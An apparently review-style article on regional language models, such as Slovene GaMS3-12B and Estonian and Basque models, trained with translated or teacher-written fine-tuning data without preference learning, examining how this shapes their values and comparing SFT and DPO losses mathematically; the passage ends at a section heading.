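# Non-English language models aligned only by supervised fine-tuning: translated and repurposed training data and their effect on values

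## How a language model becomes an assistant, and what its values are taken to be

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The best-known ones learn mostly from English. Universities, public institutes and companies elsewhere have responded by building regional models for the speakers of one language or country, such as Slovene, Polish, Hindi, Arabic or Swedish. To save resources, many of these projects teach the model to behave as an assistant with borrowed material, such as machine-translated English instructions, older datasets rewritten as questions and answers, or answers generated by a larger model. They also skip the last stage of the usual training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Researchers have begun to ask how these shortcuts affect the values that the finished models express.

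### From predicting text to answering questions

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs a huge collection of text through the network and adjusts its internal numbers to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, illustrates this with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush's name and then went on to write about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, gave only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

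Pretraining needs far more text than is available in most languages. In *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language*, Vreš, Arčon and colleagues (2026) put the available Slovene corpora at around 40 billion tokens, compared with 30 trillion for Meta's Llama 4. The team, at the University of Ljubljana, therefore took an existing base model, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and trained it to predict about 140 billion more tokens of text, a step called continued pretraining. Much of this text was Slovene. The team included some English so that the model would not lose what it had already learned, and added Croatian, Bosnian and Serbian because they are closely related to Slovene. Even this early stage used translated text, with English Wikipedia paired with a machine translation into Slovene making up about nine tenths of the first batch.

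The result is still a base model, though one with much better Slovene. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns it into an assistant. The developer collects instructions, attaches an answer to each, and trains the model to reproduce the answer when given the instruction. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text now consists only of instructions and answers. The Ljubljana team used roughly 196,000 training examples in two rounds, the first covering many kinds of task and the second aimed at conversation.

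Most leading models go on to preference learning, the stage that uses comparisons, but Vreš and colleagues had no preference data for Slovene and used the second round of SFT instead. Their model, GaMS3-12B, is therefore an SFT-only model. It has a win rate above 60 per cent in the Slovene LLM Arena, where its results are comparable to those of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. A model can evidently be useful without preference learning, but these results don't measure its values.

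### One prompt in both stages

For an experiment in *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) had a language model write two opposed answers to the prompt "How do you think we should handle violent criminals?" One answer calls the death penalty a deterrent and a just and necessary punishment for the worst crimes. The other rejects it because it is irreversible and can lead to wrongful executions, and argues for rehabilitation and secure imprisonment.

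SFT would train the model on only one of these answers, say the first, making each word more likely given the question and the preceding words. Nothing in the example marks the verdict on the death penalty as more important than the answer's length or phrasing, so the model is trained to copy all of it. The second answer never appears, so the model gets no information about what the first is better than.

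In preference learning, the model learns from preference pairs, each made of two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Bhatia and colleagues prepared their pairs in two versions, one with the supportive answer marked as chosen and one with the labels swapped, so the same text taught the opposite lesson. More generally, Lambert describes SFT as pushing the model, token by token, towards a specific response, while preference training works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid.

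However, raters mark which answer they prefer without saying why. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) points out that they may be reacting to an answer's fluency, accuracy or helpfulness rather than its values. If both answers about violent crime opposed the death penalty and the rater preferred the shorter one, training on that pair would teach the model to give shorter answers.

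Developers have two main ways of using such pairs. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and to score any answer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely while keeping the language model fairly close to its starting version. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, needs neither a reward model nor new answers. It trains the language model directly on the stored pairs, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, as compared with a fixed copy of the starting model.

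Either way, the model is trained on somebody's preferences. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF, relied on about 40 mostly English-speaking labelers (Türkoğlu, *Large Language Models*, 2026). Türkoğlu also reports that pretraining GPT-3 took about sixty times as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage for the largest InstructGPT models, though this figure leaves out the cost of collecting the human judgements.

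### Where the answers come from

An SFT-only model depends entirely on its example answers for the assistant stage, so their origin matters. Three kinds of data recur:

- Translated data are instructions and answers that a machine has carried over from another language, usually English. Example: someone asks a chatbot in English for help with an email, a model replies in English, and a translation system turns both into Slovene.
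- Repurposed data are existing material in a new form. Example: an article from the Slovene Wikipedia becomes a question whose answer stands in the article.
- Native data come from speakers of the language, in that language. Example: a Slovene speaker writes a question about Slovene grammar and answers it.

The Aya project, an international effort under the research group Cohere For AI, produced human-written, templated and translated training data. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports 204,114 examples in 65 languages that fluent speakers wrote or corrected by hand. The project produced about 2,500 times as many, 513 million examples in 114 languages, by fitting existing datasets into question templates and translating others. The companion paper, *Aya Model* (2024), notes that human-written instructions cost far more to collect, and that collecting them gets harder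 as the number of languages grows.

In practice the kinds of training data overlap. The Slovene team used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o to write about 12,000 of its questions from Slovene news, theses and Wikipedia. A model whose output is used to train another is called a teacher model, and the new model can pick up its traits. For the conversation round, Vreš and colleagues translated answers by Qwen3, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and at an early stage found that their Slovene assistant frequently referred to itself as "Qwen". They found 694 conversations that contained the name and had the answers regenerated. A tendency to side with one view of immigration, spread thinly over tens of thousands of answers, would be much harder to find than a name.

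Translation leaves behind translationese, the unnatural wording that marks a text as a translation. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) credits the term to Gellerstam (1986). *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a language model translated the German phrase *mehr Lebensqualität zu gewinnen* as "gain more quality of life", where an English writer would put "improve the quality of life". The literal version is intelligible and arguably accurate, but few people would write it. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, was 620.5, compared with 27.6 for the natural version.

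Literal translation can also destroy meaning. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) collects 600 cases, including one in which a translation system turned "this dope watch" into the Swedish for "this drug watch". More subtly, translated texts tend to have simpler vocabulary and sentences, more explicit wording and a more cautious style. Kunz adds that simple classifiers can reliably pick out translated texts and can even identify the source language.

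### What researchers mean by values

Translationese concerns wording. A translated answer in faultless Slovene can still express every opinion in the English original, and the research on values tries to measure those opinions.

Researchers in this area can study a model's values without assuming that it believes anything. Bhatia and colleagues define values as the positions that underlie a model's responses to questions that call for a judgement, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", rather than only a fact, such as the current immigration rate. They let the model answer freely and classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. They take the model's value on immigration to be its average stance over many questions and answers.

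The other common approach uses opinion surveys. The World Values Survey, run every five years in about 120 countries, has more than 600 questions on subjects such as family, religion, work and politics. Researchers put similar questions to a model and check which population its answers resemble. The target is the spread of opinion within a country. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) observe in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that some Danes oppose abortion, but the issue divides Denmark much less than it divides the United States. A model that matched Danish values would reproduce that balance.

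Both measures have weaknesses. Rystrøm and colleagues found that models' positions varied more between repeated rounds of questions than human populations' survey results did between repeated samples, so a model's score may partly reflect noise. Survey questions are also about abstract principles. Yao and colleagues collected questionnaires and responses to concrete situations from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and the questionnaire answers only weakly predicted what people prioritized in a particular situation. A regional model could therefore match its country's survey results and still give advice that its users find foreign.

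### Fluency, cultural knowledge and refusal

Three other qualities are easy to mistake for values, partly because developers often report them under the same heading of alignment or localisation.

A model's fluency in a language is poor evidence about its values, even though a model that writes good Danish can seem Danish. Rystrøm and colleagues tested the connection in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Among Google's Gemma models, better command of a language went with a closer match to its speakers' values. Among OpenAI's models, it did not do so outside English.

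Knowing about a culture is different from sharing its values. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) separate values, or what people believe, from practices, or what people do. Their questions about practices include which Hindu god has the form of a monkey (Hanuman) and whether a dinner guest in India may acceptably eat with the left hand. A well-read outsider can learn the answers without adopting any of the culture's beliefs. A model also may not use what it has learned. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) cites work by Kharchenko and colleagues in which models recognised that countries differ in their values but often failed to adjust their advice accordingly.

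Developers count refusing harmful requests as part of safety. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, describe the standard method as fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals. The roughly 88,000 conversation examples used to train GaMS3-12B included 459 human-written safety prompts of this kind. Such training reveals little about a model's stance on abortion or immigration. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) distinguishes requests for propaganda or targeted persuasion, which a model might have to refuse, from ordinary political questions, which it would still answer. A stance would show in its answers to the ordinary questions.

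The separation is imperfect, because researchers classifying stances count a refusal to discuss a contested topic as neutral. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral examples from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, and judged 62 per cent to be refusals and 38 per cent to be balanced discussion. A model trained on such data might seem even-handed when it has mostly learned to refuse.

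### The question

The Slovene model shows how many people and models can contribute to an assistant's training. Google chose the text for the original base model. Users of a public chatbot site typed many of the prompts, Qwen3 wrote the replies, and another model translated them. Gemini and GPT-4o supplied much of the rest. Leading models of this sort have generally been through preference learning, so the judgements of raters elsewhere may reach the Slovene model indirectly, through the answers it copied. Slovene speakers contributed much of the text for continued pretraining but only a small part of the example answers, and the model never trained on their choices between replies.

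If a developer carries out only the supervised step and uses borrowed data, the model could end up expressing the values of the people who speak its language, the values already present in the base model, or the values of the people or models that wrote the answers.

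## Developers' records: where the instruction data come from and why training stops there

Most of what outsiders know about a regional model's training comes from its developers' technical reports. These reports are good evidence of what a team did but weaker evidence of why, since they may describe data cleaning for pages and then explain a missing stage of training in half a sentence.

### Translated Alpaca and converted datasets

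In 2023 researchers at Stanford had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 English instructions with answers, and released them as a training set called Alpaca. Developers in other countries soon machine-translated Alpaca and fine-tuned Meta's Llama on the translations. In *Does the English Matter?*, Pucci and Ranaldi (2023) list Chinese, German and Arabic versions and an Italian one named Camoscio. The method needed so little computing power that they could reproduce the models on a single workstation.

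Pucci and Ranaldi trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama on the English Alpaca and on each of four translations, then tested each version on question answering in its own language. The translated versions did poorly. On MLQA, which requires finding the answer in a passage, the English version scored 89 per cent and the others averaged 34. On MMLU, an exam-style test across 57 subjects, the English version scored 42 per cent and the others averaged 24. Llama's pretraining data contained far less Chinese or Arabic than English, so bad translation is only one possible cause. Adding about 20,000 examples of sentences translated to and from English raised the MLQA average from 34 to 64 per cent.

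Developers adopted translated data because training on English data alone often gave worse results. In *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2024) translated a cleaned copy of Alpaca into eight languages and compared several ways of using the same amount of training compute. Models trained only on the English version coped with Spanish and French but mostly did very badly in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese. Training on a small sample drawn from all the languages took no more compute and gave much more consistent results, so the paper recommends it to developers with little money, even though it relies on machine translation. The paper also warns that translation introduces errors, makes answers less fluent and can spoil some tasks. For instance, an exercise in correcting English grammar may make no sense if the translation system has already corrected the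 mistake.

The other early source was older research datasets, which language researchers had spent years building for narrow tasks such as deciding whether a review is favourable. Muennighoff and colleagues wrapped many of these in instruction templates to make the xP3 collection, so that a review and its label became a request and a reply. The templated part of the Aya collection did the same on a larger scale. According to Chen and colleagues, Muennighoff's team also found that machine-translated instructions worked better than English ones alone and, on several tests of language understanding, better than non-English prompts written by people.

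Translated Alpaca data leave more room for opinion than converted datasets, where the reply is often a label or a short phrase from a passage. Alpaca's answers are free text on many subjects, so a developer who translates them also carries over whatever views text-davinci-003 expressed in them. Bhatia and colleagues later measured the views that model expresses.

### The Slovene recipe

GaMS3-12B, which the Ljubljana team described in March 2026, uses much better teacher models and a mix of translated, converted and newly generated data. Vreš and colleagues fine-tuned it in two rounds, first on 107,604 training examples and then on 88,585.

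| Round | Material | Training examples | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open questions | 28,704 | Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o wrote question and answer |
| 1 | Closed questions | 10,825 | The same two models wrote questions on Slovene texts that contain the answers |
| 1 | Writing tasks | 9,056 | The same two models wrote task and text |
| 1 | Digital humanities | 9,135 | An earlier Slovene instruction dataset |
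| 1 | Questions about Slovene | 1,884 | A language advice service, an annotated corpus and handwritten questions |
| 1 | Mathematics and science | 38,000 | NVIDIA data, 20,000 of them translated by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| 1 | Programming | 10,000 | English datasets translated by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| 2 | Conversation | 88,126 | Public chatbot prompts with answers by Qwen3, mostly translated |
| 2 | Safety | 459 | People wrote the prompts |

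For the open questions, the team picked 20 broad subjects with 30 subtopics each, using a news industry classification and the categories of Wikipedia and the Encyclopaedia Britannica. Gemini and GPT-4o then supplied the questions. The team based the writing tasks on common chatbot requests, with 400 examples each of emails, essays and stories, 140 each of texts such as recipes and speeches, and 25 each of rarer ones such as petitions. This gives good coverage of encyclopaedia topics, but not of what Slovenes argue about. Speeches and petitions also have to take a side, which came from the teacher model unless the task specified one.

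The conversation data went through more steps:

1. The starting point was a cleaned set of about 273,000 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a record of what visitors typed into a public chatbot site. NVIDIA had already replaced the original replies with new ones from Qwen3-235B.
2. The team removed near-duplicates within each category, which left about 80,000 conversations.
3. An earlier Slovene model, GaMS-27B-Instruct, translated them.
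4. The team kept a translation only if its length was between 0.73 and 1.35 times that of the original. Outside this range it had often found invented or missing text.
5. It regenerated the replies in the 694 conversations that mentioned Qwen, with a prompt that told the model it was GaMS.
6. It added about 20,000 conversations in English, because an early version of the assistant answered English questions in Slovene.

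The length filter is a sensible way to catch gross failures, but it does not check meaning. It would pass a translation that turned a cautious recommendation into a firm one, or a reply left in English, whose length ratio is exactly 1. Some replies could well have been left in English, since Vreš and colleagues also tested GaMS-27B-Instruct as a translator and found that it produced output in the wrong language in 27 per cent of cases, compared with 0.35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GaMS-27B-Instruct also made formatting errors in 62 per cent of cases. The team used a special prompt for the conversation data, so the error rate there may have been lower.

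Very little of the final mixture clearly comes from Slovene speakers writing in Slovene. The safety prompts and the questions about the Slovene language together make up 2,343 examples, 1.2 per cent of the total, and even some of these derive from an annotated corpus. The answers to the closed questions, though, come from Slovene news, theses and Wikipedia.

The team had good reason to trust this kind of data. Two of its earlier models, GaMS-9B-Instruct and GaMS-9B-Instruct-Nemotron, differ only in the examples used for SFT. In the Slovene arena, where users compare two anonymous answers, the first ranks among the worst models. The second ranked fourth on 13 January 2026, with a win rate of 64 per cent, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Developers who have seen a change of examples make that much difference may well decide to concentrate on the SFT data.

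However, comparing the pair doesn't show what preference learning would have added, since neither model went through it. The comparison is also weak evidence about values. Vreš and colleagues say the conversation data makes a model friendlier, more elaborate and better at following a requested format, and voters may be rewarding those qualities. GaMS3 came slightly below both of the team's earlier Nemotron models. Vreš and colleagues think this is because its Slovene reads a little more like machine translation, and they name the reliance on translated data, particularly in SFT, as the main drawback of their approach.

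The developers say only that the conversation round replaces preference training "due to a lack of preference data for Slovene".

### The Estonian recipe

Estonian developers faced a similar shortage at about the same time but continued training after SFT. In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) adapted two 8-billion-parameter base models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and the Swiss model Apertus, then fine-tuned them on 766,000 instruction-answer pairs. About 82 per cent of the pairs are entirely in English, including 556,000 from the Tülu 3 collection.

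The largest part of the Estonian data is 46,000 questions that members of the public sent to a language advice service, with replies by professional linguists. About 18,000 more examples come from converted Estonian test sets, whose original tasks were to mark the names in a text, pick the more likely cause or effect of an event, or correct grammar. For another 36,000, Gemma 3 27B translated English prompts and then answered them in Estonian. In the Slovene method, by contrast, the translator received a finished English answer. Answering directly in Estonian might produce more natural wording, but the content still comes from the teacher model.

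In both Estonia and Slovenia, the clearest native contribution to the instruction data is material about the language itself. This material is useful for teaching a model to inflect nouns correctly, but it probably does nothing to give the model Estonian or Slovene values, because explanations of grammar rarely express views on subjects such as immigration.

After SFT, Dorkin and colleagues ran DPO on HelpSteer3-Preference, a set of human comparisons from NVIDIA that contains no Estonian. They followed a Finnish project and relied on cross-lingual transfer, meaning that a model may apply what it learns from comparisons in one language to its answers in another. DPO took only 26 GPU-hours, compared with 240 for SFT and about 10,600 for the continued pretraining of the Llama version.

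It is unclear whether DPO helped. Dorkin and colleagues had 74 Estonian speakers compare pairs of models that differed in one design choice: whether the Estonian text was repeated, whether training started from Llama or Apertus, whether English and code were mixed in, or whether chat vector merging was used. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of DPO, and the team says it made no systematic effort to optimise the preference stage.

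Chat vector merging did help, and it is another way to work around the shortage. The team subtracted the weights of Meta's base Llama from those of Meta's own assistant version and added half of the difference to the Estonian model. The annotators preferred the merged model in every category, and its score on an Estonian instruction-following test rose from 51.7 to 61.4. Meta's assistant had been trained with preference learning, so the merger may well have carried over some of the effects of that training.

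The Estonian model's preference training therefore included no judgements about Estonian answers. This makes the model less different from GaMS3 than it looks, at least in whose values it picks up. DPO on borrowed comparisons adds another foreign influence to those already in the SFT data, and that influence could be helpful or harmful.

### Two routes to a Basque assistant

Basque is a useful test of the Slovene explanation, because two groups worked on it under similar conditions and made opposite choices.

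Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi (2024), in *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*, followed the standard sequence with translated data throughout. They machine-translated No Robots, which has 9,500 human-curated examples, and SlimOrca, which has about 518,000 examples generated with GPT-4. They lacked preference data in Basque but still aligned the model, using preference data that had also been machine-translated. Together, the two stages improved instruction following by 24 points, as graded by a native speaker.

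In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) collected human preferences on Basque answers but did not train on them. They compared ways to build a Basque assistant from different combinations of starting models, Basque text and instructions. To avoid the influence of an outside teacher, they had Llama 3.1's assistant version generate four million English instructions with answers, and used their own Basque base model to translate examples from this set. Training on one million examples gave better results overall than training on all four million. They then opened a public arena to compare the resulting models, where about 1,680 people cast 12,890 votes in 14 days, judging content and language quality separately.

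Sainz and colleagues explain that they left out a preference stage because it would have doubled both the experiments and the human evaluation. Their reason was workload rather than scarce data. They published the votes so that others could use them.

The Basque developers also had less need for preference learning. They got their best results by starting from Meta's finished assistant instead of its base model, and they expected its safety training to survive. GaMS3, the Slovene model, started from the base version of Gemma 3. Both models are SFT-only in that their own developers applied no preference learning, but the Basque model inherited the effects of Meta's preference learning in its weights. GaMS3 could pick up such effects only from the text it trained on.

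### How common stopping at SFT is

The Slovene and Basque cases show that capable research groups still release SFT-only models, but not that most regional developers do. Several recent projects trained their models beyond SFT.

| Model | Language | Preference stage | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GaMS3-12B | Slovene | None | None |
| Instruction-tuned Latxa | Basque | None | 12,890 native votes, collected but not used in training |
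| Llama-eus-8B-instruct | Basque | Yes | Machine-translated |
| EstLLM | Estonian | DPO | HelpSteer3-Preference, with no Estonian |
| AMALIA | European Portuguese | DPO | 478,000 pairs from several sources |

*AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes the Portuguese model in the last row. A Korean project used a method related to DPO that doesn't need preference pairs, and Vreš and colleagues report that the team behind Bielik, a Polish model, applied reinforcement learning after SFT. These are only the projects whose methods are easy to check, so they don't show how common each approach is across the field. Many regional models plausibly stop at SFT, particularly if one counts the Alpaca translations of 2023, but a handful of reports is too few to estimate the proportion.

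### The supply of preference data

Data for preference learning are scarcer than data for SFT, even in English. *TaP* (2025), which proposes a way to generate comparisons automatically, notes that preference training has far fewer open datasets and that most open datasets for both stages are in English. Three collections illustrate what is available to developers working in other languages.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the set used for Estonian, has 40,476 comparisons, of which 8,063 are in 13 languages other than English. Chinese makes up 30 per cent of the non-English comparisons. Vietnamese, Dutch, Polish and Indonesian have fewer than 200 comparisons each, and Slovene, Estonian and Basque have none.

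Three to five annotators judged every pair and justified their choice in a sentence or two. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part across the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements that agreed best and discarded the pair if even those were far apart, since this suggested that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. They also removed potentially unsafe prompts and answers. This filtering makes sense for training a model to be accurate and helpful, but it is a limitation for values, because people's disagreements about abortion or immigration are likely to look like excessive subjectivity too.

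*INDOPREF* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) describes a small native dataset for Indonesian. Fluent speakers prepared 522 prompts, and five language models answered each one. Two groups of native annotators then rated the answers for relevance and fluency and picked an overall favourite, which yielded 4,099 pairs. Their agreement was very high, at 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency on a scale where 1 is perfect. Such ratings can teach a model what good Indonesian looks like, but nobody asked the annotators which answer fitted their moral or political outlook. Wiyono and colleagues add that the annotators were few and came from a fairly narrow section of the population.

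The French government runs a much larger effort, the site compar:IA, where anyone can type a request, read two anonymous answers and vote for one. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, counted more than 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026, with about 89 per cent of the data in French. The site doesn't pay its users or require an account. About 6 per cent of the topic labels on its prompts are for politics and government and another 7 per cent are for social issues and human rights, so some of the votes probably concern contested questions. Heavy use in schools and universities skews the sample.

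This is the closest thing to a large native record of what one language community prefers, but developers can't freely train on all of it. The votes and conversations are openly licensed, while the terms for answers from proprietary models and some open-weight ones allow analysis and evaluation but not training. The site has begun to expand to other languages, starting with Danish.

### Testing the reasons for stopping

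Vreš and colleagues say they stopped at supervised fine-tuning because data were scarce, and Slovene preference data are scarce. The arena in Ljubljana collects native comparisons, but the vote counts of its top fifteen models totalled only about 1,600 in January 2026, with each vote counting towards two models. Scarcity does not fully explain the decision, however, because Slovene also lacked native conversations, and the team responded by translating 80,000 of them.

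It could have translated comparisons in the same way. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) describes experiments with only 3,000 pairs per language, which a GPT-5 model translated from UltraFeedback, an English preference dataset. DPO was also already familiar in Ljubljana. GaMS-9B-SFT-DPO-Translator, which translated Wikipedia for GaMS3's pretraining, had been trained with it, as the name indicates. The translator produced output in the wrong language in 0.9 per cent of tests, compared with 13.5 per cent for the general-purpose GaMS-9B-Instruct.

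A team could still have good reason to translate conversations but not preference comparisons. If raters preferred an English answer for its tone or phrasing, both answers may sound equally stilted in translation, and the label would then record a difference that the translated text has lost. Vreš and colleagues don't make this argument, so this is a guess at what "lack of preference data" means.

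When researchers explain in general terms why training stops at supervised fine-tuning, they most often mention cost. *Scaling LLM Alignment for Low Resource Languages*, a project description from the Basque research group Ixa, calls the human labour needed for each language a significant barrier and points out that Meta has not released Llama 3's alignment data. The same page records a grant of 128,000 GPU-hours. A small language community can evidently get computing time on that scale, but money for thousands of hours of careful reading is harder to find.

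Professional annotation to NVIDIA's standard is probably out of reach for most such projects, but volunteer annotation is more feasible. The Basque arena gathered four times as many comparisons in two weeks as the translated experiments used per language, and Slovene has more speakers than Basque. However, Sainz and colleagues offered prizes for activity, which attracted people who voted carelessly to win them, and the team had to find and ban these users. I therefore think cost is a strong reason for a project to lack excellent preference data, but a weak reason to have none at all.

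Licences also limit which preference datasets developers can use. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's terms of use can limit commercial use of datasets judged by GPT-4, such as UltraFeedback. HelpSteer3-Preference avoids this problem because its answers come from models whose terms permit reuse, and its own licence allows commercial training. Similar restrictions apply to teacher answers used for SFT, so they can't explain why a team would use a teacher model's answers but avoid its judgements.

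Developers who can't pay people might use a language model to compare the answers. How well this works outside English is uncertain. On the Indonesian pairs, Wiyono and colleagues found that the best automatic judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the human choice 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-4.1 agreed 70 per cent of the time with English instructions and 63 per cent with Indonesian ones. A dataset labelled this way would contradict native speakers on at least a quarter of its pairs.

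Multilingual judge models are improving. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained open judges on data in 72 languages. These judges outperformed much larger models on multilingual tests, and the team also used them successfully to prepare preference training for another model. However, the judges still worked best when their instructions and reasoning were in English, and agreement on general quality doesn't guarantee agreement on values.

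Some developers build preference pairs without a judge. The AMALIA team noticed that some abilities specific to Portuguese tended to decline in preference training, and added 180,000 entries in which a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answers. The labels rest on the assumption that the small model's answer is worse. Such pairs are easy to produce and probably a reliable guide to competence. The labels reflect no deliberate judgement about values, but any systematic difference in stance between the models that wrote the preferred and rejected answers would become part of the training signal.

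Developers can avoid the need for paired data. *Expanding Foundational Language Capabilities in Open-Source LLMs through a Korean Case Study* (2025) uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, citing the cost of collecting pairs and DPO's greater demand for memory. This method needs only single answers marked as desirable or undesirable, and a chatbot's users could mark them with one click. Memory is a real constraint for a group with few graphics cards, but the 26 GPU-hours in Tartu suggest that it is rarely the deciding factor for anyone who can afford continued pretraining.

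A better technical reason for stopping at SFT applies to languages the model handles poorly. According to *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a study of language tutoring in African languages, DPO teaches preferences and not knowledge, and a model whose answers are all weak has trouble learning what makes one better than another, so SFT has to come first. This is a reason to postpone preference learning, and it hardly applies to GaMS3, which already competes with GPT-4o in Slovene.

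Finally, a small team may doubt that it could detect an improvement. GaMS3's win rate of 61 per cent came from only 95 votes, giving a margin of error of roughly ten points, so a modest gain from DPO would have been too small to detect. Standard benchmarks can also miss improvements. In the Basque study, adding instruction data to models built on Meta's assistant raised their arena scores by nearly 100 points but barely changed their benchmark results.

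Developers can also overcome this obstacle with some organisation. Dorkin and colleagues needed only 74 annotators and 80 short conversations to detect the effect of chat vector merging, and could have tested DPO in the same way. Measuring a change in values would take different questions. The Basque voters judged content and language, and the Estonian annotators judged fluency, grammar, instruction-following and usefulness. A model could therefore win more votes after preference learning without anyone noticing that its stance on contested issues had shifted.

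## Theory: what copying answers and comparing answers can each teach

Whether preference learning would shift a model's stance depends first on what its training signal contains, and simple mathematics can show this without training a model. SFT and preference learning both adjust the network's weights in small steps to reduce a number called the loss, but their losses depend on different things.

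### The two losses

For an instruction x and an answer y, let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives that answer. The loss for one SFT example is

SFT loss = −log π(y | x) = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

Here y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the answer's tokens in order, and each term uses the probability of one token given the instruction and the tokens before it. The logarithm is zero for a probability of 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls, so the loss is low when the model is likely to write the answer itself. Training reduces the average loss over all the examples.

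For a preference pair, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use

DPO loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

The chosen answer is y⁺ and the rejected one is y⁻. The fixed copy of the starting model is π₀, so each fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since preference training began. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A higher value of the positive number β keeps the model closer to its starting version.

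Before training, both fractions equal 1, the square bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer while halving that of the rejected one, the bracket rises to 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.63. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer became half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two fractions.

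### An example with three features

Theorists often replace the network with a much simpler model. It describes each answer by a list of features, φ, and has a list of adjustable weights, θ, one per feature. An answer's score, θ·φ, is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights, and its probability is proportional to exp(θ·φ). Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, use a version of this model to study which rejected answers are most useful for training. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) shows that under this model, DPO reduces to logistic regression, a standard statistical method for two-way choices, applied to the differences between the answers' features.

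The training steps follow in a few lines:

1. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the model divides exp(θ·φ) by Z, the sum of that quantity over all possible answers. The log-probability of an answer is therefore θ·φ − log Z.
2. As θ changes, the first term changes in proportion to φ(answer). The second changes in proportion to the average φ of the answers the model currently gives.
3. An SFT step therefore moves θ along φ(answer) minus the model's average φ.
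4. In DPO, the chosen and rejected answers respond to the same instruction and share the same Z, which cancels. The step moves θ along φ(chosen) minus φ(rejected), and gets smaller as the gap between them widens in the right direction.

Suppose the features are helpfulness, translationese and a stance, such as support for immigration. A machine-translated answer that is helpful and supports immigration has the features (1, 1, 1). The model's own answers average (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), meaning they are not yet very helpful, are written in fairly natural Slovene, and are evenly split on immigration. The rejected answer, (0, 1, 1), is as stilted and supportive of immigration as the translated one, but unhelpful.

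| Feature | Translated answer | Model's average | SFT push | Rejected answer | DPO push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Translationese | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Stance | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

SFT copies every feature of the answer, including the two that the developer didn't want. It pushes the model most strongly towards translationese, because that is where the answer differs most from what the model already does. SFT could therefore do the most damage to the Slovene of a base model that already writes it excellently. DPO trains on the same translated answer but pushes the model only towards helpfulness.

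SFT changes the model less as the model's average approaches that of the data. If 80 per cent of the training answers about immigration support it, the simple model settles at supporting it 80 per cent of the time.

These numbers are illustrative, and in a neural network the cancellation is approximate. Cai and colleagues derive their features from how the network responds to small changes in its weights at the start of training, and hold those features fixed. In a real network, the features change during training.

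*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO can make the chosen answer less likely too, which the loss permits as long as the rejected one falls further. Training a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest and made "Yes" more likely. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts lowered its refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. The problem came mainly from pairs whose two answers had very similar representations inside the network, and removing those pairs largely prevented it. A developer therefore can't assume that the effects of two nearly identical translated answers will cancel out.

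### Marking an answer as wrong

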